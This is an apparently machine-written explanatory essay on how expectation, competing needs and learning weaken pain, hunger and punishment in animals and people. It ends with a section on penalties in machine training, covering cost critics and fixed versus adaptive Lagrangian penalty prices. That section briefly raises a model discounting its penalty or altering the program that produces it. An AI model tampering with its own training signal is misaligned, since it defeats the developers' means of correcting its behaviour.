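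Controlled experiments on expectation have found small effects. Khalid, Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping expectancy-based appetitive placebo effects onto the brain in women*, gave 255 women a drink of water. They told some that it would reduce hunger and others that it would increase it, and made no claim to the rest. All three groups were hungrier by the end. Hunger rose less in the women who expected a reduction than in those who heard no claim (*d* = −0.31), but the Bayes factor of 1.03 is almost no evidence either way. There was better evidence that these women wanted snacks less (*d* = −0.44, Bayes factor about 11). The suggestion may therefore have affected how they valued food more than how hungry they felt.

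It is unclear whether such suggestions affect the body's hunger signals. Khalid and colleagues cite evidence that telling people about the calories in a food can alter the release of hormones that signal fullness. But *Satiety-enhancing placebo intervention decreases selective attention to food cues* found no change in ghrelin, a hormone that increases appetite, after a placebo that was supposed to make people feel full, though each group had only 10 to 12 people.

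### A mouse's prediction of being full

Experiments on mice show more directly that an expected meal can change hunger signals. *Recent Advances in Neural Circuits for Taste Perception in Hunger* describes AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus that drive eating. Destroying these neurons makes adult mice stop eating, and activating them makes a fed mouse eat about as much as one that has fasted overnight. In a hungry mouse, the neurons' activity starts to fall before the first bite, so signs of food alone can quiet an inborn hunger signal.

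*Estimation of Current and Future Physiological States in Insular Cortex* (Livneh, Sugden et al., 2020) reports recordings from the insula of hungry and thirsty mice. Background activity in the insula changed slowly as eating or drinking returned the mice to a normal physiological state, and did not simply follow their behaviour. A cue for food or water briefly shifted this activity towards the pattern seen after mice had eaten or drunk enough.

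The researchers also activated hunger or thirst neurons in mice that had already eaten and drunk. In *Cortical estimation of current and future bodily states*, Livneh reports that cues then pushed the insula's activity beyond its existing pattern for fullness. He concludes that the insula predicts the body's future state by combining signals about the present state with signals from the amygdala that food or water is coming.

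The shift was temporary, so it would not let a mouse ignore hunger for long, and the recordings cannot show whether the mouse felt less hungry. But the prediction does affect the body. Litvak, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Insular cortex predictions regulate glucose homeostasis*, found that a burst of insula activity just before a meal is essential for the body to release insulin in advance.

The insula can also suppress eating. *The anterior insular cortex unilaterally controls feeding* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) found that unpleasant signals from the internal organs activate certain neurons at the front of the right insula in mice. Strongly activating these neurons made the mice eat less, and inhibiting them restored appetite that the signals had suppressed. Feeling ill can therefore override hunger through the cortex, much as hunger can suppress pain.

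### Reflexes, time limits and practice

| Signal | How long people can resist it | Does a reflex take over? |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | About three minutes on average in ice water | At the start, when the hand jerks back |
| Breathlessness | About a minute without training, and over 11 minutes at the extreme | At the end, when the person usually has to breathe |
| Nausea | Varies with the cause | Sometimes, as vomiting |
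| Hunger | Weeks, in some cases until death | No |

How far the will can override an aversive signal depends a lot on when the reflex acts. The withdrawal reflex makes a cook drop a hot pan before she can decide anything, but she can then choose to pick it up again. The reflex to breathe acts after a person has decided to hold their breath, and usually overrides that decision. Hunger triggers no reflex that forces a person to eat, so it competes with their other goals for as long as it lasts.

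The effects of practice also vary. Expert meditators mainly seem to mind pain less, while experienced divers may also have a weaker response to carbon dioxide. Wolters and colleagues describe experiments in which people spent time in a room before anything there made them feel sick. This usually reduced the nausea that the room itself later provoked, so it weakened a learned response but not necessarily the inborn one.

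Relief from hunger can also fade with repetition. In *Taking Placebos as Needed to Reduce Appetite*, Unger and Schienle (2023) gave 41 people placebos to take whenever their appetite rose and compared them with 34 people who received nothing. The placebos reduced reported appetite only on the first two days of the week-long trial.

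## Why would a brain let predictions weaken its own alarms?

Expectation, attention and effort can all weaken an aversive signal to some degree. This ability seems dangerous, given the burns and fractures of people born unable to feel pain. Researchers have two main explanations for why evolution might have favoured it. One is that an animal sometimes has something more urgent to do than protect an injury, so its pain should weaken. The other is that signals from the body are unreliable, and a good prediction makes them more accurate. The explanations differ on how long the aversive signal would stay weak and what the animal would learn in the meantime.

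### Pain gives way to something more urgent

The usual example is the soldiers wounded at Anzio, most of whom wanted no pain medication. Henry Beecher, the army doctor who questioned them, later found that civilian surgical patients wanted painkillers far more often, although their wounds were generally smaller. Beecher attributed the difference to the meaning of the wound, which was a way out of the war for a soldier and a misfortune for a civilian. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups also differed in many other ways. The soldiers were already in a hospital when Beecher questioned them and no longer had to fight, so their case fits a change in how the brain evaluates an injury at least as well as it fits a competition between urgent needs.

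The neuroscientist Howard Fields developed the idea of competition into the motivation-decision model. In this model, the brain keeps comparing the value of responding to a painful stimulus with the value of whatever else the animal could do, such as eating or escaping a predator. The comparison need not be conscious. If the other activity has more value, descending modulation suppresses the pain signal through the OFF-cells of the RVM. If responding to the pain has more value, the ON-cells strengthen the signal. A conflict between goals at the action stage can therefore change the signal at the entry stage. Van Strien and Hollmann likewise describe the descending pathways as subject to "survival priorities".

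Suppressing an aversive signal early prevents reflexes that would interfere with what the animal is doing. An animal that keeps lifting an injured foot, for example, cannot run well. The animal could instead receive the full signal and act against it, as the cook does when she carries the hot pan to the counter, but a strong signal would still drive those reflexes.

Some of the best evidence for a competition comes from hungry mice. Nicholas Betley's team at the University of Pennsylvania reported in 2018 that hunger reduced the animals' responses to lasting, inflammatory pain but left their responses to sudden pain intact. This makes sense because a starving mouse still needs to jump off a hot surface, but it could die of hunger if it rested an inflamed paw until it healed. The effect came from AgRP neurons, the hypothalamic cells that drive eating. Activating the connection from these neurons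 to the parabrachial complex, which relays alarm signals in the brainstem, blocked responses to inflammatory pain about as well as painkillers did.

*A parabrachial hub for need-state control of enduring pain* (Goldstein, 2025) traced lasting pain to a varied group of parabrachial neurons that carry the Y1 receptor. According to Penn Today, these neurons respond briefly to a new injury and then keep firing steadily, even when the animal no longer shows outward signs of pain. Hunger, thirst and fear can all quiet them by causing other neurons to release neuropeptide Y, which acts on the Y1 receptors and reduces the pain signal. This gating happens at the relay, one of the five stages.

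Pain can also suppress the drive to eat. *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception* (Phua, Tan and colleagues, 2021) describes parabrachial neurons that respond to noxious stimuli and connect to the lateral hypothalamus, which helps control feeding. Activating these neurons made mice eat less often and work less for food. They are distinct from the neurons that send danger signals to the amygdala, so pain seems to have a separate pathway for suppressing appetite.

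In a hungry mouse, however, one inborn signal suppresses another without any learning. This shows that the brain has an inborn way to weaken the alarm, but not that predictions can use it. Fear is a better candidate, because animals can learn what to fear. Priority also does little to explain placebo analgesia, since a volunteer with an inactive cream on his arm has no need more urgent than responding to the heat.

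### Combining a noisy signal with a prediction

The second explanation treats pain like other kinds of perception. The same burn does not produce exactly the same nerve impulses every time, so the brain has to estimate from them how serious the injury is. In 2014, Büchel and colleagues argued that placebo analgesia occurs because the brain makes this estimate by combining the incoming signal with what it already expects, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable.

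In the simplest version, the expectation and the input are each a number with a spread, σ, that measures how uncertain it is. The felt pain is a weighted average of the two:

felt pain = *w* × expectation + (1 − *w*) × input

*w* = σ²(input) / [σ²(input) + σ²(expectation)]

The felt pain is an average of the expected pain and the input, each weighted by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its spread. Suppose someone expects pain of 30 out of 100 and the input is 60. If both have a spread of 10, the weight on the expectation, *w*, is 100/200, or 0.5, and the felt pain is 45. If the expectation is more certain, with a spread of 5, *w* rises to 100/125, or 0.8, and the felt pain is 36.

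Combining the expectation with the input can make the estimate more accurate. When both have a spread of 10, the combined estimate has a spread of about 7, so it will usually be closer to the truth than either source alone. This only works if the expectation deserves the confidence placed in it. If a person is confident and wrong, the combined estimate is worse than the input alone.

A wrong expectation can be slow to correct if the person learns from the pain they felt rather than from the input, which they cannot observe separately. Suppose the expectation moves a fifth of the way towards the felt pain on each trial. With the confident expectation, the felt pain on the first trial is 6 points higher than expected, so the expectation rises by only 1.2 points, although it is 30 points too low. The gap between expectation and input shrinks by 4% per trial.

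| What the expectation moves towards | Gap at the start | Gap after ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| The input itself | 30 | about 3 |
| Felt pain, when both spreads are 10 | 30 | about 10 |
| Felt pain, when the expectation's spread is 5 | 30 | about 20 |

The confident person would need about 55 trials to learn what someone learning directly from the input would learn in ten.

It is reasonable to combine the two sources, but the person in the example learns too slowly. A statistician who started with the same confident expectation and then took ten independent readings averaging 60 would estimate about 51, leaving a gap of 9 rather than 20. The person does worse because the expectation first pulls the felt pain towards itself, and the learning rule then moves the expectation only a fifth of the way towards that distorted value. The need for accurate perception can therefore explain why predictions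 affect pain, but it does not justify using the altered pain as the only teaching signal.

A mistaken expectation weakens the pain that would have corrected it. Suppressing pain to prioritize another need doesn't have this problem built in. When hunger suppresses a mouse's pain, for example, the pain can return once the mouse has eaten.

Seymour's account, in which pain exists mainly to teach and to control behaviour, gives the brain a further reason to adjust it. Strong pain is of little use when an animal can neither escape a burn nor learn from it, and more useful when the burn is surprising and avoidable. On this view, felt pain need not be the brain's best estimate of the damage. Uncertain expectations have less influence on pain in the weighted-average account, whereas in a control account uncertainty can itself be a reason for more pain, because there is more to learn.

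### Expectations that sustain themselves

Marieke Jepma began studying how people learn from pain after noticing that some volunteers kept expecting bad pain however often they felt something milder. She did the resulting research in Tor Wager's laboratory at the University of Colorado Boulder and published it in 2018. The Association of American Universities' *The More Pain You Expect, The More You Feel, New Study Shows* describes the work.

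Jepma and her colleagues ran two experiments, with 26 and 34 people. In the training, which the philosopher Andy Clark explains in *Hacking the Predictive Mind*, participants saw abstract shapes, each paired with a drawing of a thermometer showing a high or low temperature. In the test, they saw a shape, rated how much pain they expected, received real heat on the forearm or lower leg, and rated how much it hurt. The heat was unrelated to the shape. The second group did this in a brain scanner for an hour.

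People reported more pain after the high-temperature shapes. Their automatic bodily responses and the Neurologic Pain Signature were also stronger, so the learned cue changed more than the ratings. The signature was also stronger in Necka's experiment with warning sounds. According to *Self-reinforcing expectancy effects on pain* (2015), an early summary of the work, these effects did not fade with repetition, even though participants could have noticed on every trial that the shapes meant nothing.

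The participants also showed confirmation bias, a tendency to learn more from evidence that agrees with a belief than from evidence against it. After seeing a high-temperature shape, they revised their expectations more when the heat hurt more than expected than when it hurt less. After a low-temperature shape, they revised them more when the heat hurt less than expected.

In *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* (2026), Yazdanpanah, Jung and colleagues tested whether the effect needs any training. They showed 111 people ten dots before each burst of heat and said the dots were ratings from ten earlier participants. In fact, a computer placed the dots at random around a high or low value, and the heat was 48, 49 or 50°C whichever value it used. Participants still reported more pain after high dots than after low ones. The difference shrank modestly over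 three days but remained substantial at the end of 72 trials.

The researchers fitted models much like the worked example to these ratings. On average, expectation had a weight of 0.21 in determining the felt pain (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.24), so the heat influenced it far more. With this weight and the same learning rate of a fifth, a gap of 30 would shrink to about 5 in ten trials and almost vanish long before the 72nd. Distorted perception alone therefore cannot explain why the effect lasted. Yazdanpanah and colleagues make the same point about Jepma's results, which only a model with both distorted perception and confirmation bias could reproduce.

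Another made-up example shows what confirmation bias adds. Suppose the input is 50 on half the trials and 70 on the rest, whatever the cue. A learner corrects 40% of the error when the pain matches the cue and only 10% when it does not. After a low cue, the expectation will settle around 54, because 40% of the 4-point gap down to 50 equals 10% of the 16-point gap up to 70. After a high cue, it will settle around 66. The 12-point difference never disappears, even though the true average is 60 after either cue. With a weight of 0.21, this would make the same heat feel about 2.5 points worse after the high cue.

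In the experiment, confirmation bias was about as strong for cues for low pain as for cues for high pain. A falsely reassuring expectation can therefore last as long as a falsely alarming one. Jepma gives an everyday example of each in the University of Amsterdam's *Expectations influence both pain perception and learning about pain* (2018). A patient who expects walking to hurt after surgery may dismiss a painless walk as a coincidence and fail to notice that she is recovering. Someone who expects a treatment to work may blame continuing pain on a bad day.

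It is less clear how much of this is specific to pain. Yazdanpanah's participants showed the same bias when they judged other people's pain from videos and when they rated the mental effort of rotating objects in their heads. People whose own pain ratings followed the dots closely also tended to follow them when rating others' pain (correlation 0.54) and mental effort (0.29). This looks like a general habit of judgement, and part of it could be a habit in using rating scales. A model in which people base their ratings on the dots and learn nothing fitted the pain ratings worse than the learning models did, though it fitted some participants best in the other two tasks. Jepma's brain and bodily measurements are better evidence that expectations can affect pain itself.

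People's expectations do not always follow their training. *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* gives the example of the gambler's fallacy, in which someone expects a win because they have just lost several times. In Jepma's data, people's stated expectations influenced their pain beyond the effect of the cue itself, so asking for them on every trial was useful.

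### Does the brain weigh signals by their reliability?

Pain ratings move towards what people expect, but they would also do so if people merely stuck close to a number they had just seen, so this shift alone does not support the inference account. If that account is right, the same expectation should have more influence when the person is more certain of it.

*Expectation generation and its effect on subsequent pain and visual perception* tested this with cues whose values varied in their average and in how tightly they clustered. A tight cluster should produce a more certain expectation. Participants rated either painful heat or the contrast of a flickering checkerboard, and both kinds of rating moved towards the cue's average. But the clustering mainly affected the visual ratings and had little effect on pain. This is a serious problem for the inference account, whose central claim is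 that the brain weights expectations by their certainty.

The brain scans in the same study showed effects in the SIIPS, which also fell with the placebo cream in Colorado, and in the nucleus accumbens. They showed none in systems for early perceptual processing, so if the brain was combining expectation with the input, it apparently did so late. Activity in the PAG did resemble an error signal for pain that was worse than expected, as a prediction-based account would suggest.

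Other evidence is more favourable. In an experiment without cues, 27 people rated and predicted heat pain that rose and fell in a pattern they could learn. Their confidence affected how strongly their predictions influenced the pain they reported. Perhaps people weigh certainty they have built up through experience, but not certainty they read off a display. Nobody has established this, and the two experiments differed in many other ways.

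The simple weighted average also implies that an expectation shifts pain in proportion to its error. If the expectation has half the weight, an error of 10 points shifts the pain by 5, and an error of 60 shifts it by 30. This would be dangerous, because a person who expected a light touch could badly underrate a severe burn. *Boundary effects of expectation in human pain perception* therefore predicted that cues would lose influence when the stimulus differed greatly from what they had indicated. Two datasets supported this, one of them with a preregistered analysis.

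Participants were told that the cues were always truthful, and the original analysis assumed that they kept believing this. *Dynamic learning of the meaning of information changes pain perception*, a later analysis, found that the ratings better fitted a model in which people revised what each cue meant after every trial. A badly wrong cue may therefore have had less influence because participants had learned to distrust it, not because the brain rejects any expectation that differs too much from the input. This weakens the evidence for a safety limit. It also supports the inference account, because the better-fitting model is Bayesian, meaning that it updates beliefs according to how uncertain they are.

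It also seems to conflict with Jepma's finding that people fail to unlearn misleading cues. The size of the errors may explain the difference. Yazdanpanah's participants received heat within a range of 2°C, where a misleading cue is easy to overlook, whereas the studies of large errors deliberately made the mismatch obvious. If this is right, small errors in expectation can last a long time because people don't notice them, while people would usually correct large ones, provided they survive the experience that reveals the error.

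Neither explanation covers all the evidence. Priority fits the findings on hungry mice well, and inference fits those on cues and creams, though the brain does not seem to weigh pain as precisely as the formula requires. The two explanations are compatible, because an animal has to estimate how serious an injury is before it can decide whether something else matters more.

### When the alarm becomes too loud

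If predictions can weaken pain, the same process should be able to strengthen it. Nocebo hyperalgesia is an increase in pain caused mainly by expecting worse pain. Researchers produce it by reversing the methods they use for placebo analgesia, or by letting a volunteer watch someone else apparently suffer from the treatment. The experiment with the supposed capsaicin cream suggested that this expectation can affect the dorsal horn.

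Anxiety seems to contribute to the pain that negative expectations produce. *How Negative Experience Influences the Brain* describes an experiment in which volunteers took a sham pill that supposedly increased pain. They reported more pain, and the levels of two stress hormones in their blood rose. Diazepam, which reduces anxiety, prevented both effects. Proglumide, which blocks the chemical messenger cholecystokinin, prevented the extra pain but not the rise in stress hormones. The hormonal response therefore does not automatically cause the extra pain, which may have its own chemical pathway.

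That review covers 22 studies and describes their findings as diverse and poorly replicated. It excluded experiments that failed to produce a nocebo effect, which was reasonable for a review of brain mechanisms. The 22 studies therefore cannot show how reliably a negative suggestion makes pain worse.

Jepma suggests that self-sustaining expectations might help explain why some people's pain continues after an injury has healed. Someone who expects a movement to hurt feels more pain from it and learns little from the times it doesn't hurt. But her volunteers were healthy and felt an hour of safe heat, so the link with chronic pain is still a hypothesis.

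The evidence for changes in the alarm relay is firmer, at least in mice. Smith, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Sex differences in the role of parabrachial in nociception and pain*, recorded from parabrachial neurons in awake mice before and after constricting a nerve in the face. After the injury, the responses to heat were three times as large and lasted more than three times as long. A typical response lasted 10.5 seconds, though the heat lasted only five. Before the injury, the neurons responded only to painful temperatures, from about 45°C. Afterwards they also responded to harmless warmth, and one began firing at around 30°C.

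Learning can affect this relay too. Smith and colleagues found that parabrachial neurons quickly began responding to a harmless stimulus after the researchers paired it with a painful one. A prediction of pain can therefore activate the alarm before any damage occurs, which is useful when the prediction is right.

In *Parabrachial bombesin receptor subtype 3 neurons facilitate heat hypersensitivity in persistent pain*, Allen, Rodríguez-Palma and colleagues (2025) identified some of the cells responsible for the increased sensitivity. These parabrachial neurons barely responded to painful heat in healthy mice but responded strongly once a paw was inflamed. Suppressing them reversed the mice's extra sensitivity to heat, and destroying them beforehand prevented it, but sensitivity to touch remained. Some of these neurons have the Y1 receptor, through which hunger and fear reduce lasting pain,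 so part of the circuit that lets urgent needs suppress pain can also sustain it.

Descending modulation can change in a similar way. Van Strien and Hollmann explain that the locus coeruleus, where the noradrenaline pathway to the spinal cord begins, can reduce acute pain but may add to chronic pain, partly through its connection with the dorsal reticular nucleus.

The changes in these mice followed nerve injury or inflammation, not a mistaken belief. They also did not account for all of the pain, since the parabrachial responses in Smith's mice returned to normal size after about six weeks, while the animals were still hypersensitive. If a patient's relay has changed like this, her expectation that movement will hurt is accurate, and correcting her beliefs would not by itself weaken the alarm.

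## Why can punishment that still hurts fail to change behaviour?

In principle, punishment can fail to change an animal's behaviour even when the pain signal is at full strength. A rat that dreads a shock may keep pressing the lever that delivers it because it has not learned that the lever is the cause. It may also know the cause but want the reward more, or the shock may have come to signal something good.

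### Not knowing what causes the punishment

Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, trained 48 hungry rats to press two levers for food. Then, for six days, both levers still delivered food, but pressing one also switched on a warning signal, at most about once a minute. The signal, a tone or a flashing light, ended in a foot shock. Pressing the other lever switched on a different signal that ended harmlessly.

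The researchers could now measure two things a rat might learn from the same shock. A rat that fears the warning signal presses less while the signal is on, and one that has worked out what causes the shock also avoids the dangerous lever the rest of the time. A rat that barely felt the shock, or felt it and didn't mind, should show little of either kind of learning.

Only 15 of the 48 rats clearly learned to avoid the dangerous lever. The other 33 (69%) pressed both levers a little less than before. Yet the two groups reduced their pressing by similar amounts when the warning signal came on, and they had worked equally hard for food before the shocks began. The 33 rats seemed to fear the shock without connecting it to their own actions. Rats that receive shocks regardless of what they do show the same general caution.

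This conclusion is slightly weaker because the researchers increased the shock when a rat did not slow down, and the insensitive rats had larger increases. Those rats may have been less sensitive to the shock itself and shown normal fear only because their shocks were stronger. Shock strength did not predict fear or avoidance on the last day, which counts against this explanation, but 48 rats are too few to rule it out.

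Rats cannot report what they believe, so the same laboratory designed a computer game for people. In *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2021) had 135 students click on two planets. Each click had a 50% chance of earning 100 points. Later, clicks on one planet also had a 20% chance of attracting a pirate ship, which usually took a fifth of the player's points six seconds after it appeared. Clicks on the other planet attracted only harmless ships.

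Again about two-thirds of the players (92) failed to avoid the dangerous planet. They disliked losing points as much as the others did, and they knew which kind of ship attacked, but most had not learned which planet attracted it. They also liked winning points slightly less than the successful players did, so an unusually strong liking for reward cannot explain their persistence.

### What happened when people learned the rule

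If people keep choosing a punished action because they don't know it leads to the punishment, telling them should change their behaviour. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*, had 404 students play three rounds with the pirates and then told them which planet was attracting the pirates. The students had to pass a quiz on this before playing the last round. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits*, repeated the experiment with 267 people from 24 countries and found almost the same proportions.

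| | 404 students (2023) | 267 people in 24 countries (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided the planet after experience alone | 104 (26%) | 70 (26%) |
| Avoided it once told | 191 (47%) | 126 (47%) |
| Mostly carried on | 109 (27%) | 71 (27%) |

Reading a few sentences changed how nearly half the players behaved, after three rounds of losses had failed to. The rest are harder to explain. Many still blamed the safe planet, although they had just passed the quiz. Some changed their beliefs but kept clicking. To test whether this was habit, Zeng and colleagues asked players how they had divided their clicks and which division would have earned the most. The persistent players described their own behaviour accurately and thought it was the best strategy, so they were acting deliberately. When 128 of the participants played again six months later, most behaved as they had the first time.

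Rare punishment was less effective, even when it was severe. In one of the 2023 experiments, some players had a 10% chance per click of attracting a pirate who took 40% of their points. Others had a 40% chance of attracting one who took 10%. The average loss per click was about the same, but players avoided the frequent, mild punishment more. Players whose punishment had been rare were also more likely to ignore the explanation, perhaps because they had clicked so often without harm that they did not believe it. Delaying the ship by up to three seconds made no clear difference.

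Losing points in a game is not painful, and people may try harder to identify the cause of pain. However, the rats received real shocks and failed at a similar rate. Both groups felt the punishment but failed to learn what caused it.

### Wanting the reward more

An animal that knows a lever can bring a shock may still decide to press it. Vincent Pascoli, Christian Lüscher and their colleagues tested this in mice in 2018 (Nature News, *Brain circuits of compulsive drug addiction identified*, 2018). The mice could press a lever for a reward, a laser that activated dopamine neurons in the midbrain, which addictive drugs also activate directly or indirectly. They pressed it avidly for 40 minutes a day over almost two weeks. The researchers then added a brief foot shock on a random third of occasions. About 40% of the mice cut back sharply, while the other 60% kept going.

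Just before the mice that persisted pressed the lever, communication increased from the orbitofrontal cortex, which contributes to decisions, to the dorsal striatum, which contributes to voluntary action. Inhibiting this pathway with light made them press less, but only while the inhibition lasted. The synapses between the two regions were also stronger in these mice than in those that gave up. These synapses were weak in mice that received shocks but could not use the lever, so shocks alone do not strengthen them.

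The researchers then altered the synapses directly. Weakening them made persistent mice less willing to risk a shock, and strengthening them made mice that had given up start pressing the lever again. Both changes lasted six days. The mice that had given up must have felt the shock and connected it with the lever, so neither numbness nor ignorance probably explains why they started pressing again, unless the procedure also disturbed what they had learned.

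The persistent mice did not clearly value the reward more. Before the shocks began, both groups stimulated themselves about equally often, and they worked equally hard when the researchers kept raising the number of presses required. The groups differed only when they had to weigh the reward against a shock. The altered pathway may therefore affect how the brain resolves that conflict when selecting an action, rather than how much it values the reward.

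Similarly, Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues (2022) found in *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* that only some mice kept taking cocaine when they risked a shock. The dorsal striatum has two main types of output cell. In all the mice, synapses from the orbitofrontal cortex onto one type grew stronger as the animals learned to take cocaine. Pascoli and colleagues found that the synapses onto the other type grew stronger only in the mice that persisted, and only during the sessions with shocks.

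Researchers disagree about how well this describes addiction. Lüscher's *The transition to compulsion in addiction* contrasts this account, in which the cortex gains influence over behaviour, with evidence that addiction involves habit and a loss of control by the prefrontal cortex. Many researchers also treat drug use despite punishment as a sign of unusually strong motivation, but most of the rats in the 2019 two-lever study ignored shocks while working for ordinary food pellets.

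### When a shock means food

Punishment can also lose its effect through counterconditioning, in which an animal learns to associate something unpleasant with something good. In the classic example, Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at an injury that came before food. Maria Erofeeva used an electric current as the injury, weak at first and then stronger. After training, even a strong current made the dogs turn towards where the food arrived, and Pavlov wrote that their pulse and breathing hardly changed.

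The training largely failed when the current passed through skin lying directly over bone. Pavlov argued that a hungry dog's reaction to food is stronger than its defence against an injury to the skin, but weaker than its defence against a threat to the bone. When the researchers kept moving the current to new places, the dogs' defensive reactions eventually returned, suddenly and violently, and even a weak current could then provoke them.

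The shock may have stopped hurting the dogs. If they had merely put up with the pain to get food, their hearts should have raced, but their pulse stayed steady. That fits a shock that was no longer unpleasant, but it also fits descending modulation having weakened the signal in the spinal cord. Nobody in Pavlov's time could record from the dorsal horn to find out which had happened.

### Learning to like chilli

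People can describe what they feel when they eat chilli. Capsaicin excites nociceptors in the mouth, and young children and most animals avoid it. Rozin and Schiller (1980), in *The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans*, interviewed, observed and tested people in Mexico and the United States to find out how this aversion reverses. They concluded that chilli eaters still felt the burn but liked the same sensation that puts other people off, so their evaluation of the signal had changed from bad to good.

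Eating gradually spicier food seems to be enough to produce this change in people, but exposure has much less effect on animals. *Some chimps like it [spiced crackers] hot* (Improbable Research, 2010) describes a Mexican village where almost everyone over five or six liked the burn of chilli. None of the village's animals preferred chilli, although they ate it in leftovers every day. The difference could be social, since Rozin attributes the liking largely to social pressure and teaching in *How do we grow to like the foods we once hated* (WGBH, 2015). However, Rozin also studied two captive chimpanzees that acquired a taste for spiced crackers, so the change is not unique to humans.

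Rozin and Schiller also suggest that people enjoy the burn because they know it is a false alarm. The mouth signals an injury and the body reacts, but nothing bad happens, much as on a roller coaster. On this view, the later pleasure depends on the initial aversion. In a teaching clip from Macmillan, Rozin reports that people most like the pepper just below the one they find intolerable, and that thrill-seekers must feel safe to enjoy themselves. If so, the liking has a limit, and someone who enjoys a hot curry would still spit out something that seemed to be really burning her. But the 1980 paper treats the false alarm as one of several explanations. People might instead come to like chilli because it improves bland food, or because of its effects after they eat it.

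### Telling a weak signal from a disregarded one

How often someone repeats a punished action does not reveal why they do it. Simple arithmetic shows the problem:

value of acting = reward − *p* × harm

Here *p* is how likely the person thinks the action is to bring the punishment, and harm is how bad the punishment is for them. Suppose the reward is worth 10, the harm is 60 and *p* is one third. The value is 10 − 20 = −10, so the person stops. If a weaker signal reduces the harm to 15, the value rises to +5 and the person carries on. The same happens without a weaker signal if the harm stays at 60 but either *p* falls to one twelfth or the reward rises to 25. If the punishment has become pleasant, the harm is negative and adds to the value.

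Other tests can separate these cases. The table shows what each one should find if a single explanation is correct.

| Test | Weak signal | Missed cause | Outweighed | Changed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a warning of a punishment that the subject did not cause | Little fear | Normal fear | Normal fear | Little fear, perhaps eagerness |
| Make the cause obvious | Little change | Usually stops | Carries on | Carries on |
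| Make the cause obvious and offer the same reward without the punishment | Little preference | Takes the safe reward | Takes the safe reward | May choose the punishment |

The warning test is the most useful for detecting a weak signal, and the 2019 rat experiment relied on it. How strongly an animal jumps at the shock is less useful because it is a poor guide to what the animal learns. Making the punishment stronger also does little to reveal a weak signal, since a strong enough shock may stop an animal whether its pain signal was weak or its reward was large.

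A researcher can make the cause of the punishment obvious by telling a person the rule or punishing an animal every time it acts. If the subject then stops, it had probably carried on because it didn't know what caused the punishment. If a person carries on, the researcher still has to ask what they believe, because more than a quarter of the players carried on after being told the rule, and many of them still had it wrong.

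A weak signal and a changed meaning are the hardest to tell apart, since both can remove fear. People can rate how intense a sensation is separately from how much they like it. Chilli eaters should rate the burn as normally intense but say they like it, whereas someone with a weak signal should rate it as mild. Expecting relief can also lower the intensity rating, so the test should include some burns that come without warning. In animals, researchers would have to record from the dorsal horn and the parabrachial complex before and after training. If a dog salivated at a shock while both areas responded as strongly as before, the signal would have reached the brainstem intact and its meaning would have changed later in processing.

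## How could a fixed penalty lose its hold on a trained machine?

The rats and players who carried on despite punishment did receive it. A machine's designers determine whether it receives a penalty at all, and in what form.

### What corresponds to pain in a machine

Designers can use a penalty in three ways. A training program can use it as a number for adjusting a model's weights, the internal settings that determine how the model behaves. The machine can observe it as an input while acting, as a robot might read a collision sensor. Or the unwanted condition can trigger an automatic response, such as a shutdown. An animal's pain does all three, but in machines they are often separate.

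Language models mostly receive penalties during training. The model writes an answer, a separate program scores it, and an optimiser changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The text that the model reads normally doesn't include the score, so the model has no incoming signal to weaken. After training, the deployed model keeps the habits that the penalty produced, but it may no longer receive any penalty that it could gate.

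Brains also inherit pathways that can gate aversive signals, such as the rat's pathway from the cortex towards the spinal cord. A typical training program has no pathway from the model's weights back to the penalty, so a penalty of 10 remains 10 unless the model can alter the program or the data that produce it.

Some training methods do subtract a prediction from the penalty, which looks more like the effect of expectation on pain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cost critic, a learned estimate of how much cost will follow from a given situation. Each action is scored by how far its cost is above or below that estimate. If the critic predicts a cost of 4, an action that costs 10 counts as 6 worse than expected, and a harmless one counts as 4 better. The gap between them is still 10, so training favors the harmless action as strongly as before. Expecting relief from a cream,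 by contrast, makes the burn itself hurt less.

The comparison with animals works better at the stages of learning and action. A learner can receive a penalty at full strength and still come to discount it, acting as if it mattered less than its designer intended.

### A price or a limit

The simplest way to penalise a learner is to put a price on each unwanted event. The learner then maximises

expected reward − λ × expected cost

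where the cost counts the unwanted events and λ (lambda) is the price of each one. For a fixed λ, the best policy is whichever one has the highest total, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains. Nothing in this objective limits the number of violations. If λ is 10, a violation that brings in 11 is worth committing every time.

Designers can set a limit instead. The learner maximises expected reward on condition that the expected cost stays at or below some value *d*. A common method keeps the formula above but changes λ during training:

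new λ = λ + η × (measured cost − *d*), or zero if the result is negative

Here η (eta) sets how fast λ changes. Suppose λ is 10, η is 100 and the limit is violations in 1% of attempts. If the learner breaks the rule in 5% of attempts, λ rises by 100 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 4, to 14. λ keeps rising until violations fall to the limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) treats this as a control system, in which the limit works like the temperature setting on a thermostat.

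Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) proved in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that, with an adjustable λ, behaviour meets the limits in the long run and the reward comes close to the best possible. Their theorem assumes that the learner finds the best policy for each value of λ, that some policy satisfies every limit with room to spare, that rewards are bounded, and that the measurements are correct on average.

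But the guarantee holds only while λ keeps changing. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give the example of a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two outer areas and as much time as possible in a middle one. If the weights are fixed and one outer area is worth more than the other, the robot does best by never visiting the less valuable one. If the two outer areas are worth the same, it has no reason to divide its time as required. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes the method as certain to converge to the best policy, given unlimited data. The patrol example shows that this is too strong as a general claim. The limitation matters for deployment because a developer who freezes a model keeps a single policy and stops adjusting λ.

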